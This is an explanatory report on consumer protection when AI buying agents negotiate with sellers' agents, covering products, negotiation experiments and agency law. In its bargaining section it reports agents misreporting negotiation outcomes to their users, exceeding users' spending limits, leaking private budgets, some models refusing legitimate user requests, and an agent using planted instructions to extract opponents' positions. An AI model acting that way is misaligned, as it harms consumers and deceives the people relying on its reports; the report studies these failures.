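# Consumer protection when AI agents buy from sellers' agents

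## What happens when a buying agent meets a seller's agent?

A buying agent is software that searches, bargains, orders or pays on a consumer's behalf. A seller's agent is software that offers goods, bargains or sets prices on a seller's behalf. For most of the history of online shopping, a person read the page and placed the order. When agents handle both sides of a sale, they can settle the product, price and terms, and the consumer may first see the result on a card statement or when the goods arrive.

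Consumer protection law limits what businesses may do to people who buy for private use and helps decide who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom wrote most of it before software could make purchases. Contract, payment and competition law also affect such sales. Depending on which law applies, the loss may fall on the consumer, the seller, the bank or the agent supplier (the company that provides the consumer's buying agent).

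### The parties

An ordinary card purchase by agent can involve seven parties.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Consumer | The instruction, the spending limit, the accounts the agent can reach and, in some products, the final approval |
| Agent supplier | What the buying agent searches, how it ranks results, when it stops to ask, what records it keeps |
| Model developer | The training and general behaviour of the AI model underneath the agent |
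| Seller | The goods, the terms of sale, delivery and refunds, and whether outside agents may use the shop at all |
| Seller's agent | What the buying agent receives about price, stock and warranty, within the room the seller leaves it |
| Card issuer | The bank's decision to approve or decline the payment, and its first answer to a refund claim |
| Card network | The rules that connect the issuer with the seller's bank, including the rules for disputes |

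One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models and supplies a buying agent that runs on them. Amazon sells goods and supplies shopping software to the people who buy them. An agent supplier may also earn money from the seller while its software shops for the buyer. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), 80% of the merchants that the outlet's research arm surveyed expect to pay a fee or commission on agent sales.

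### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper wants wireless headphones and will spend up to $200. The shopper describes the headphones to the agent, sets the limit, and provides a delivery address and a means of payment. Even careful instructions leave gaps, such as whether the $200 includes delivery and sales tax, or whether the agent may buy a refurbished pair. Commercial products have similar gaps. Rijo (2026) points out in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that when Walmart announced spending limits for agents in October 2026, it did not say whether a limit applies per order, per day or per month.

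The agent then searches. Its supplier decides which sources it consults and how it ranks the results, and sellers decide how much information to make available. PYMNTS reported that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read, so in many shops the agent has to work from descriptions written for people.

The seller's agent then makes an offer that states the price, whether the headphones are in stock, the delivery date and the warranty terms. Nearly all of these facts come from the seller, and the buying agent can check some more easily than others. For example, it can compare the price with other shops' prices, but it can't see whether the headphones are in the warehouse.

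Many online shops quote a single price, which the buying agent accepts or rejects. But if the seller's agent can negotiate, the two agents can exchange offers and counter-offers, including discounts and bundles, until one side accepts or ends the negotiation.

The buying agent either shows the shopper its choice and waits for approval, or places the order itself because the terms seem to fit the shopper's instruction. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), warns that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay at almost the same moment, which makes the transaction harder for its user to follow.

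To collect payment, the seller's bank sends a request through the card network, and the card issuer approves or declines it. The issuer normally sees the merchant, the amount and the card. It doesn't see the $200 limit the shopper gave the agent unless the payment system also carries a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the consumer allowed the agent to buy or pay. Products differ in how much access to money they give agents. Walmart's design hides card details from them. Users of the personal-agent software OpenClaw increasingly give their agents a prepaid debit card, according to *AI shopping agents*, a note on UK consumer law by the law firm CMS.

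If the shopper left the whole job to the agent, often no person examines the purchase until the seller ships the headphones. A shopper who does not want the pair can return it for a refund, under the law or the store's own policy. If the seller refuses, the shopper can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the network's dispute procedure. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the problem, which may not happen. An agent that signs in with its user's password leaves orders that look exactly like the user's own, so a household cannot tell from its order history which items a person chose. Rijo reported that Walmart gave this problem as a reason for its new system.

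### Kinds of buying agent

Companies use the word "agent" for products that do very different things. A chatbot that compares headphones and gives the shopper a link has made a recommendation, but the shopper still opens the shop's page, reads it and pays. CMS separates agents that assist with shopping from agents that also execute the transaction, and most of the hard legal questions arise only with the second kind. The British regulators similarly define an agent as a system that plans and acts over several steps, so retrieving information is not enough by itself. In March 2026 they judged that most agents in use handled only a few steps and needed close supervision.

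Some buying agents browse the web, opening the shop's pages and clicking through them as a person would. They encounter the same banners, countdown timers and "Buy now" buttons, and sometimes get stuck on them. Other agents skip the page and exchange structured messages with the seller's system through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) names two shared formats for such messages, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Much of European consumer law consists of rules about buttons and prominently displayed notices, which an agent buying through an API never encounters.

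Agents also differ in how much they may do alone. With a "human in the loop", the consumer reviews and confirms each purchase, while an agent with a "human out of the loop" makes purchases within limits the consumer set beforehand. Some products offer both settings.

Busch also distinguishes agents by where they operate. An agent inside a marketplace may favour the marketplace's own goods. An independent agent deals with many shops, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for an error. An agent in a phone's operating system could become a person's main or only way to buy from any seller.

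### What is on sale in late 2026

In September 2026, Meta launched a consumer agent called Muse and OpenAI launched one called Dots. On October 21 Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy online with the user's approval. So far Meta offers Muse only to American and Canadian users. The analytics firm Sensor Tower puts its downloads at over 10 million, The Straits Times reports in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

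These agents can buy only where sellers let them. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced separate profiles for agents, a direct gateway to the shop's systems, and terms that agents must follow. Walmart creates a profile for an agent the first time it shops through the gateway, and the customer links the profile to a Walmart account by signing in. The customer then chooses between approving every purchase and setting a limit (Walmart's examples were $50, $100 and $200). Walmart planned to launch the profiles in November. Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for.

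On October 13, Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, opened a direct connection that lets agents search a catalogue of more than a billion products, fill a cart and open the checkout. The shopper must approve the amount and the payment method before an order goes through, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*.

Amazon, by contrast, blocks outside agents, including Muse, while promoting its own tools, Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me. In November 2025 it sued the startup Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser agent covertly made purchases on Amazon's marketplace. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) places the shopping channel QVC and the fashion group Tapestry between these positions. QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps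 agents off its own checkout.

Sellers are also acquiring agents. Constructor, which supplies software to retailers, offers one that answers questions, recommends products and takes payment in a single conversation (Bacudo, 2026, *Constructor launches Stripe-powered agentic checkout*). PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes a similar product for merchants in general. These agents mostly deal with human shoppers. Walmart comes closer to a meeting of two agents, because its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini.

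People use AI to choose products far more often than they let it buy them. Manic (2026) reports in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Other figures on AI shopping mostly measure recommendation. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts consumers who click on a link from an AI source to a US retail site. These visits rose 91% in a year and were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase. In the EU, 46% of consumers use AI tools to discover products and 63% to compare offers and learn about them, according to a McKinsey survey that Busch cites.

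The forecasts are much larger. Busch cites two from late 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast that agents would handle between 10% and 20% of e-commerce transactions in 2030, and McKinsey forecast that they would orchestrate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions worldwide by that year. If the Black Friday count is roughly typical, the agents' share of orders would have to rise roughly six-hundredfold to reach even the bottom of the Morgan Stanley range.

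### Consumer law and its human buyer

Much of consumer law works by requiring sellers to give buyers information. British regulations of 2013 require an online seller to state the product's main characteristics and total price, clearly and prominently, directly before the consumer places the order. EU directives contain long lists of similar duties, and American law requires truth-in-lending notices and nutrition labels, among other disclosures.

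Consent comes after disclosure. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, the consumer must explicitly acknowledge that placing an order creates an obligation to pay, typically by pressing a button with a label that makes this plain. The United Kingdom has the same rule.

Bans on unfair practices cover lies, misleading omissions and pressure. They apply to many dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive people or push them into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown timer when there is no real deadline. The British and European tests for a misleading practice are based on whether it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. In the United States, false advertising statutes prohibit much of the same conduct.

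Withdrawal rights let some buyers undo a sale afterwards. In the EU and the UK, people who buy goods online can usually send them back within 14 days without giving a reason, and EU law now requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal button. The United States has no such general right for online purchases, so returns there depend largely on the seller's policy unless the goods are faulty or the seller misdescribed them.

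Legislators designed all of these tools for a human buyer. Busch calls EU consumer law "human-centric" and says the premise seems too obvious for anyone to state. Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher make the same point about American law in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review. They write that false advertising law, mandatory disclosure and trademarks are all based on the assumption that "somewhere in the transaction, a person is deliberating."

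Buying agents affect disclosure, consent and withdrawal rules differently. Long disclosures overwhelm people, but software can read them in full and pick out what matters to its user, so agents may even make disclosure more effective. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge a payment obligation for its user or whether the human must confirm separately. A withdrawal button is of little use to an agent that never loads the page. British rules, as CMS points out, place the duty to inform on the seller, but the seller has no influence over the buying agent's design and could send every required fact to an agent that shows the shopper none of them.

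It is debatable how far the premise fails. Where the shopper approves each order, a person still decides, though with less information. CMS also observes that people have always been able to send an assistant or a relative to buy something with their card, though AI could make this marginal situation common. The four British regulators are firm that existing law covers agents, but the old rules still have to be fitted to a sale in which nobody read the page.

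### Three headphone purchases

The shopper tells the buying agent to buy wireless headphones for up to $200. Each of the following cases starts from that instruction.

In case A, the agent buys a pair for $260, which is $60 over the limit.

In case B, the agent buys a pair for $190, although another shop sells the same pair for $140. The agent pays the extra $50 because the seller's agent gave it false information about stock and warranty.

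In case C, every seller's agent asks $195 for headphones that would cost $160 if the sellers competed. The price is within the shopper's limit, and the buying agent cannot find a cheaper offer. The sellers have made no agreement with each other.

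## How well do buying agents bargain with sellers' agents?

When a seller lets its agent negotiate, the price depends partly on how well the buying agent bargains. Researchers have tested this by having one language model haggle as the buyer and another as the seller. The buying agents usually got some discount, but weaker models got smaller ones. Some agents spent more than their user allowed or revealed the user's limit to the seller. Most of the evidence on overspending comes from models from 2025 or earlier.

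### The main experiment

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products (vehicles, electronic devices and properties) with their retail prices. Wholesale costs are often not public, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate them. Both agents saw the retail price and a short description. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buying agent knew the budget.

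The researchers told the buying agent to get the lowest price it could, to reject any price above its budget, and not to reveal the budget unless necessary. They told the seller's agent to get the highest price it could and never to sell below cost. The buying agent spoke first, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o monitored the conversation, recorded the seller's latest price and judged whether the buying agent had accepted the offer, rejected it or was still negotiating.

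Nine models from 2023 to 2025 took part: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, V3 and R1 from DeepSeek, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. Each pairing covered 50 of the products with five budgets per product, for a total of 9 × 9 × 50 × 5 = 20,250 negotiations.

The main measure is the price reduction rate, which is the retail price minus the final price, divided by the retail price. For sellers, Zhu and colleagues added up each model's profit (final price minus wholesale cost) over all completed deals and compared the total with that of GPT-3.5, the least profitable seller.

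### A car sale in figures

One of the products is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. These two figures determine all five budgets.

| Budget level | How the study sets it | Budget for the Camry | Prices that respect both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | Retail price | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
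| Mid | Halfway between retail price and cost | $24,295.50 | $21,596 to $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | $17,276.80 | None |

Suppose the buyer has the mid budget. The buying agent opens at $22,000 and the seller's agent answers with $26,500. They move to $23,000 and $25,200, then to $23,600 and $24,200, and the buying agent accepts $24,200. The price reduction rate is (26,995 − 24,200) / 26,995, or 10.4%. The seller makes $2,604, about 12% of its cost.

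If the buying agent had accepted $25,200 one round earlier, the price reduction rate would still be 6.6%, but the price would be $904.50 over the buyer's budget. An agent can bargain fairly well and still disobey its user, so the researchers counted budget violations separately. They included the low budget, under which no price satisfies both sides, to see whether the buying agent would give up, as it should.

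### Weaker agents get worse prices

OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, and GPT-3.5 was the worst as both buyer and seller. Zhu and colleagues measured how such gaps affect prices, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared. The buyer's discount averaged 6.1% when R1 bargained against itself, 3.0% with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, and 3.1% and 5.1% with the smaller and larger Qwen models as buyers. On $200 headphones, the difference between 6.1% and 3.0% is about $6.

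The study's headline figure is that users of weak buying agents pay about 2% more. The products include houses, so this figure compares average payments of more than $1.4 million, and the discount rates are probably a better guide to ordinary shopping. A weak agent could cost sellers more than buyers. R1 got an average discount of 17.4% when GPT-3.5 was selling.

The seller's model also affected the price more than the buyer's did. Changing the buying model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the selling model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. The study's design may partly explain this, because the recorded price was always the seller's latest offer, which the buying agent could only accept, refuse or try to lower.

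Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods, in which the gap between buyers was larger. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings, with $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then bargained on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the deals from one. Every agent in that copy used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

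Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four markets and estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and that Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer roughly 12% of a typical price. This may be so much more than 2% because second-hand goods have no list price to anchor the bargaining. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another market a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

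People mostly did not notice that a weaker agent had served them worse. Before the employees knew which model had represented them, they rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but chance could easily produce that split. A sample of 28 is too small to show that nobody noticed. Still, these employees could compare their results from all four markets side by side, which most shoppers can't do. Someone who buys one pair of headphones through one agent has no other result to compare the price with.

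The evidence is mixed on whether users can make up for a weaker model with better instructions. In the office trial, employees who asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which instructions did affect results. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences in their results came from the instructions. Friendly agents reached more deals but took a smaller share of the value in each. The agent with the best combined results first worked out its goals, its acceptable prices and the point at which it would walk away. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed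 more value for itself than 93% of the field.

The two results are compatible because the tournament's entrants practised in a test environment and rewrote their instructions, whereas the employees mentioned a few wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes. Most consumers will be more like the employees, so the agent supplier will choose the model and write the detailed instructions, which determine most of the agent's bargaining skill.

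### Spending over the limit

In case A, the agent pays $260 despite the shopper's $200 limit. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of error in all nine models. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller Qwen model, accepted a price above the budget in 11.8% of its negotiations as a buyer, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, o3 in 2.7% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%.

All the violations behind these averages happened with the three lower budgets. No model exceeded the retail or high budget, which would have meant paying more than the list price. Across the three lower budgets, the rates work out at about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.6% for o3. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin took similar figures for Qwen2.5-7B from the study's charts, 18.7% with the mid budget and 20.2% with the low one. Two of the three budgets leave the agent little or no room for a deal, but shoppers do ask for things at prices no seller will accept.

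Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a case from the experiment in which a buyer had $500 for an iPhone listed at about $1,000. The buyer's agent got the price down to $900 and bought it. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the study, said in the article that he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

Models that bargained better tended to make fewer mistakes overall, but o3, the best bargainer, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. A newer model that bargains well may therefore still overspend.

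No one seems to have published a repeat of the full budget test with 2026 models. The closest study, *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), extended the design to 350 products, including groceries and office supplies, but used only the high and low budgets and models no newer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Current models may well overspend less often, but these experiments don't show whether they do. Agency and payment law determine who pays when an agent overspends.

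### What happens when the seller learns the limit

An agent needs to know its user's limit so that it can tell when to walk away. But *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a seller that learns this limit knows how much it can ask.

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, sellers' agents often asked about the budget early on, and many buying agents told them. The seller's agent then moved its offers towards that number, sometimes above the list price, and the buying agent accepted. For example, a seller's agent that knows a Camry buyer has the high budget of $32,394 could ask for $28,500. That is $1,505 above the list price but still within the budget, so a spending cap would not stop the sale. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never paid more than the list price, but the other four models sometimes did.

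Agents with generous budgets also tended to stop bargaining as soon as the seller's price fell within the limit. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower with the highest budget than with the lowest. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget equals the wholesale cost needs a large discount to stay within it. But if a shopper sets a $200 limit as a precaution, the agent may treat $200 as an acceptable price.

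Newer models also leak private information. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, gave 13 models private facts about the person they represented and had the other side press for them. In one example, a buyer asks a car owner's agent for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent gives it ($12,000) despite instructions not to reveal it. Nine of the models, tested in the first half of 2026, were good at telling such probing from legitimate requests, but on new test cases this group still leaked private facts in 18% of conversations. Three others, including GPT-5, leaked in only 1% but refused or missed their own user's legitimate requests in 82%. The researchers could reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills.

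An agent can reveal a limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes a buyer of health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. Her agent raises its offers in large steps at first, then in smaller and smaller ones that level off near $3,000, so an attentive seller can estimate her budget. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the offers.

What the other side does with the information varies by model. In November 2026, Erdogan and colleagues reported on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. In one condition both agents knew only that a profitable deal was possible, and in another they knew each other's exact limits. If *v* is what the good is worth to the buyer, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price, the score for a deal is

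4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

A negotiation scores 1 if the two sides split the gain evenly and 0 if they reach no deal. For headphones worth $200 to the buyer that cost the seller $120, a price of $160 scores 1 and a price of $190 scores 0.44. When the agents learned both sides' exact limits, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. An average that low could mean that one side took slightly more than 95% of the gain in every deal, or that many negotiations failed. The score doesn't show which side gained more, and the experiment revealed both limits rather than the buyer's alone. Still, the results suggest that a leaked budget costs the consumer more with some sellers' agents than with others.

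### Endless haggling, and whether supervision helps

Some buying agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit. Zhu and colleagues saw this most often in Qwen2.5-7B with small budgets. The extra rounds waste time and computing fees, but the user keeps the money meant for the purchase.

A buying agent's tone also affects its results. Luca and colleagues instructed agents to act out emotions and found that "angry" buyers closed 0.4% of their negotiations, "happy" buyers 28.9%, and buyers without an assigned emotion 15.3%. Half of the negotiations had a budget below the seller's cost, so even a perfect agent could have closed only half. Happy buyers that reached a deal got an average discount of 10.1%, compared with 17.4% for "fearful" buyers. A supplier that makes its agent cheerful may therefore be reducing its users' discounts.

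Several commercial products ask the shopper to approve each purchase. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how an involved user changes a negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half of them, the agent could privately consult a user, played by another model, who had to approve the deal. Having a user present raised the payout for the user's side by 13.7% on average. The gain was 12.4% in a bicycle sale but only 1.4% in a car sale.

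In about 13% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misreported to the user what had happened, for instance by giving the wrong figure for the seller's offer or leaving out an important alternative. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Users could not check these reports because they could not see the conversation between the two agents. A user who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" got no better payout than an absent one. Much the same is probably true of a shopper who taps "approve" out of habit.

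### What a laboratory bargain leaves out

Many online shops set one price and do not haggle, so for most purchases a buying agent saves money by finding the cheapest shop. These experiments do not test how well agents do that. The cars and houses in the main study are among the few things consumers bargain over, so the study's results apply better to them than to headphones.

The main study also had only one seller in each negotiation, so a buying agent that refused a deal had no other shop to go to. In case B, another shop sells the same headphones for $140, so the agent should pay the first seller no more than that, even though the shopper's limit is $200. An agent that knows only the limit has no reason to hold out for $140. Some newer experiments add an alternative. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) instructs each agent that it can always trade with the market at a stated price if the talks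 fail. *AgenticPay* covers markets with many buyers and many sellers, and still found large differences between models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) includes a market with a single seller, where the buyer has the least protection. Competition ought to help an agent that bargains poorly, because comparing two prices is easier than negotiating one down.

Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters and left repeated ones to later research, so their tournament also doesn't show how reputation and repeat custom affect bargaining. The agent that claimed the most value used planted instructions to make its opponents reveal their positions. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, but the rating couldn't affect later bargains because there were none. A shop that depends on returning customers and good reviews has more reason to restrain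 its agent.

Consumers may also be at a disadvantage because sellers' agents negotiate more often. A household buys a car every few years, while a dealer's agent could meet the same model of buying agent many times a day and learn how its offers usually rise as it nears the buyer's price limit.

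## Is the consumer bound by what the agent agreed?

A shopper who lets a buying agent place orders will usually be bound by the contracts it makes, because lawmakers and courts mostly treat the software as the shopper's tool. The hard cases arise when the agent departs from its instructions, as in case A, where it pays $260 for headphones despite a $200 limit. American law gives the shopper few ways to undo that purchase, but EU law may offer a better one through a rule about order buttons. The contract with the seller is separate from the payment, so a shopper could still owe the seller money that a bank has refunded.

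### Sending a friend to the shop

Suppose the shopper had sent a friend to buy the headphones. In agency law, the rules on people who act for others, the shopper is the principal and the friend is the agent.

The friend has actual authority to do what the shopper has allowed. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A friend told to spend "up to $200" might reasonably pay $200 plus sales tax, but not $260.

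Apparent authority protects the seller. If the shopper has an account at the shop and has told the staff that the friend will be using it, the shop may rely on that, even if the shopper privately set the friend a limit that the shop never heard of. But the shop's belief that the friend has authority must come from something the shopper said or did. A friend who walks into an unfamiliar shop and announces "I'm buying this for Anna" does not gain authority by saying so.

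Ratification happens after the purchase. If the shopper learns that the friend paid $260 and keeps the headphones anyway, the purchase stands as if the friend had been authorized from the start. The shopper must first know the important facts and must accept the whole deal, so they can't keep the headphones and offer only $200 for them.

If the friend had no authority and the shopper didn't ratify the deal, the shopper owes the seller nothing. The seller can claim its loss from the friend, because a person who deals in someone else's name implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so.

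### Tool or agent?

Software does not fit this scheme well. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent takes on duties that a court can enforce. A program cannot consent or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary therefore classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as any other instrument's, even if nobody foresaw it.

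UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes the same view in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It regards automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and it kept the word "decision" out of one article to avoid implying that a system can make one. British payment practice is consistent with this view. Coyle writes in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that a consumer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound, whether or not an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket.

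Under this tool theory, the agent's order is the shopper's order. Under the rival theory, software is not a person, but the rules on authority apply to it by analogy, because a system that searches, bargains and chooses is more like the friend than a vending machine. Busch notes a growing body of scholarship that takes this second approach. The two theories can lead to different results in case A, depending on what information the seller had.

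| Case A: what the seller had to go on | Tool theory | Agent by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper had linked the agent to an account at the shop, and the seller could not see the limit | Contract at $260 | Contract at $260, through apparent authority |
| The shopper had never dealt with the shop, and the agent said it was buying for the shopper | Contract at $260 | Perhaps no contract |
| The order carried the $200 limit | Contract at $260, unless the law of mistake releases the shopper | No contract, unless the shopper ratifies it |

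A hidden limit matters in the middle row, but it may make less difference there than it seems to. The seller would argue that by giving the agent a working card, the shopper suggested it had authority. If a browsing agent fills in the checkout form as its user, the seller believes it is dealing directly with the shopper, and a court would probably protect that belief.

The analogy also has a weakness, because a seller who loses the contract with the shopper would normally turn to the agent for compensation, but software has no money. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood consider treating the agent supplier as the shopper's legal agent and the program as merely the supplier's equipment. This would solve the problem because a company can consent, owe duties and pay damages. However, the supplier would also owe the shopper loyalty, which gives suppliers a reason to avoid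 the role.

### The American statute on electronic contracts

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. New York has not, but the federal E-SIGN Act also accepts contracts that electronic agents make, if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

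An "electronic agent" in UETA is a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without anyone's review. The definition covers both a buying agent and an ordinary automated checkout. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. This answers the objection that nobody agreed to anything, but it does not settle what happens when an agent exceeds a limit its user set. In their comments, the drafters start from the principle that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. They also recognized that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to adapt.

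Section 10 gives a right to undo errors to an individual who made an error while dealing with the electronic agent of *another* person. It covers someone who types 11 instead of 1 at an automated checkout and gets no chance to correct it. It does not cover the shopper in case A, who gave the right instruction and whose own program went wrong. Commentators have read the section more broadly, as a safeguard for people whose own agents go wrong. Stern and Greenwood describe it as letting customers reverse a transaction if the buying agent gave them no means of preventing or correcting the error, and Future of Privacy Forum reads it in much the same way.

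Arguing that the buying agent belongs to its supplier, which would make the supplier the "other person" under the statute, might help a shopper who mistyped the limit as $2,000. But the sale itself would probably stand, because the statute requires the shopper to notify the other person and return whatever that person provided, and the headphones came from the shop.

Stern and Greenwood stress that where the right applies, no contract can take it away. To use it, the individual must give prompt notice on discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. Stern and Greenwood also ask whether an agent's purchase is ever final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long that chance should last. They call the implications of these provisions largely untested.

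The Future of Privacy Forum lists approval prompts among the measures suppliers use to prevent errors. A prompt gives the shopper a chance to notice the $260, but it also strengthens the case that the shopper is bound by the purchase. In Stern and Greenwood's view, a customer who could have corrected an error and did not has arguably ratified the purchase.

### When the seller should have known

Errors outside these rules fall under the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable (extremely one-sided). In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer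 with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel has no reason to suspect an error unless the agent left a note about the conference in Texas.

Case A almost certainly fails this test, because the price is ordinary for headphones and the seller had no warning. In another of their examples, an agent orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and its user would have a better argument.

If the seller also uses software, it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each if market data ran short. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange, Quoine, cut off the data, and 13 trades went through at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically.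 Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract. The programs were deterministic (they did exactly what they were programmed to do), so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended, from when he wrote the program up to the trades. The mistake would have counted if he had known, or should have known, that no one would accept such a price except by mistake, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. The majority found that this was not so. Lord Mance dissented. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered the mistake obvious.

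The majority's approach is hard to apply to a seller's agent that runs on a language model, because no programmer chose the price of $260. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

This point could decide some cases like case A. Zhu and colleagues found that many buying agents revealed the buyer's budget to the seller's agent. If a buying agent reveals the $200 limit and then accepts $260, the seller's system holds information that suggests a mistake, and Lord Mance's reasonable trader might well notice it. But buyers have long said "I can only pay $200" as a bargaining move, so a remark during a negotiation is weaker evidence of a mistake than a limit attached to the order.

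### The UN model law

UNCITRAL's Model Law sets out the tool theory in detail, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing automated actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In a purchase of headphones, these factors mostly point to the shopper, although the agent's supplier controls much of how it works.

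Article 8 provides an exception to this rule, but countries may leave it out. Under the exception, the seller could not rely on an order if the shopper could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the shopper did not expect it. In case A, the exception does not protect the shopper as long as the limit stays hidden from the seller, because the seller then has no reason to know that the shopper did not expect the order.

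The shopper might also struggle to show that nobody could reasonably have expected the overspending. UNCITRAL's guide treats information about how a system works as relevant to that question, though it concedes that users may not readily understand such information. Retailers now warn customers that agents make errors. The shopper would have a good case if the agent had sent the $200 limit to the seller with the order.

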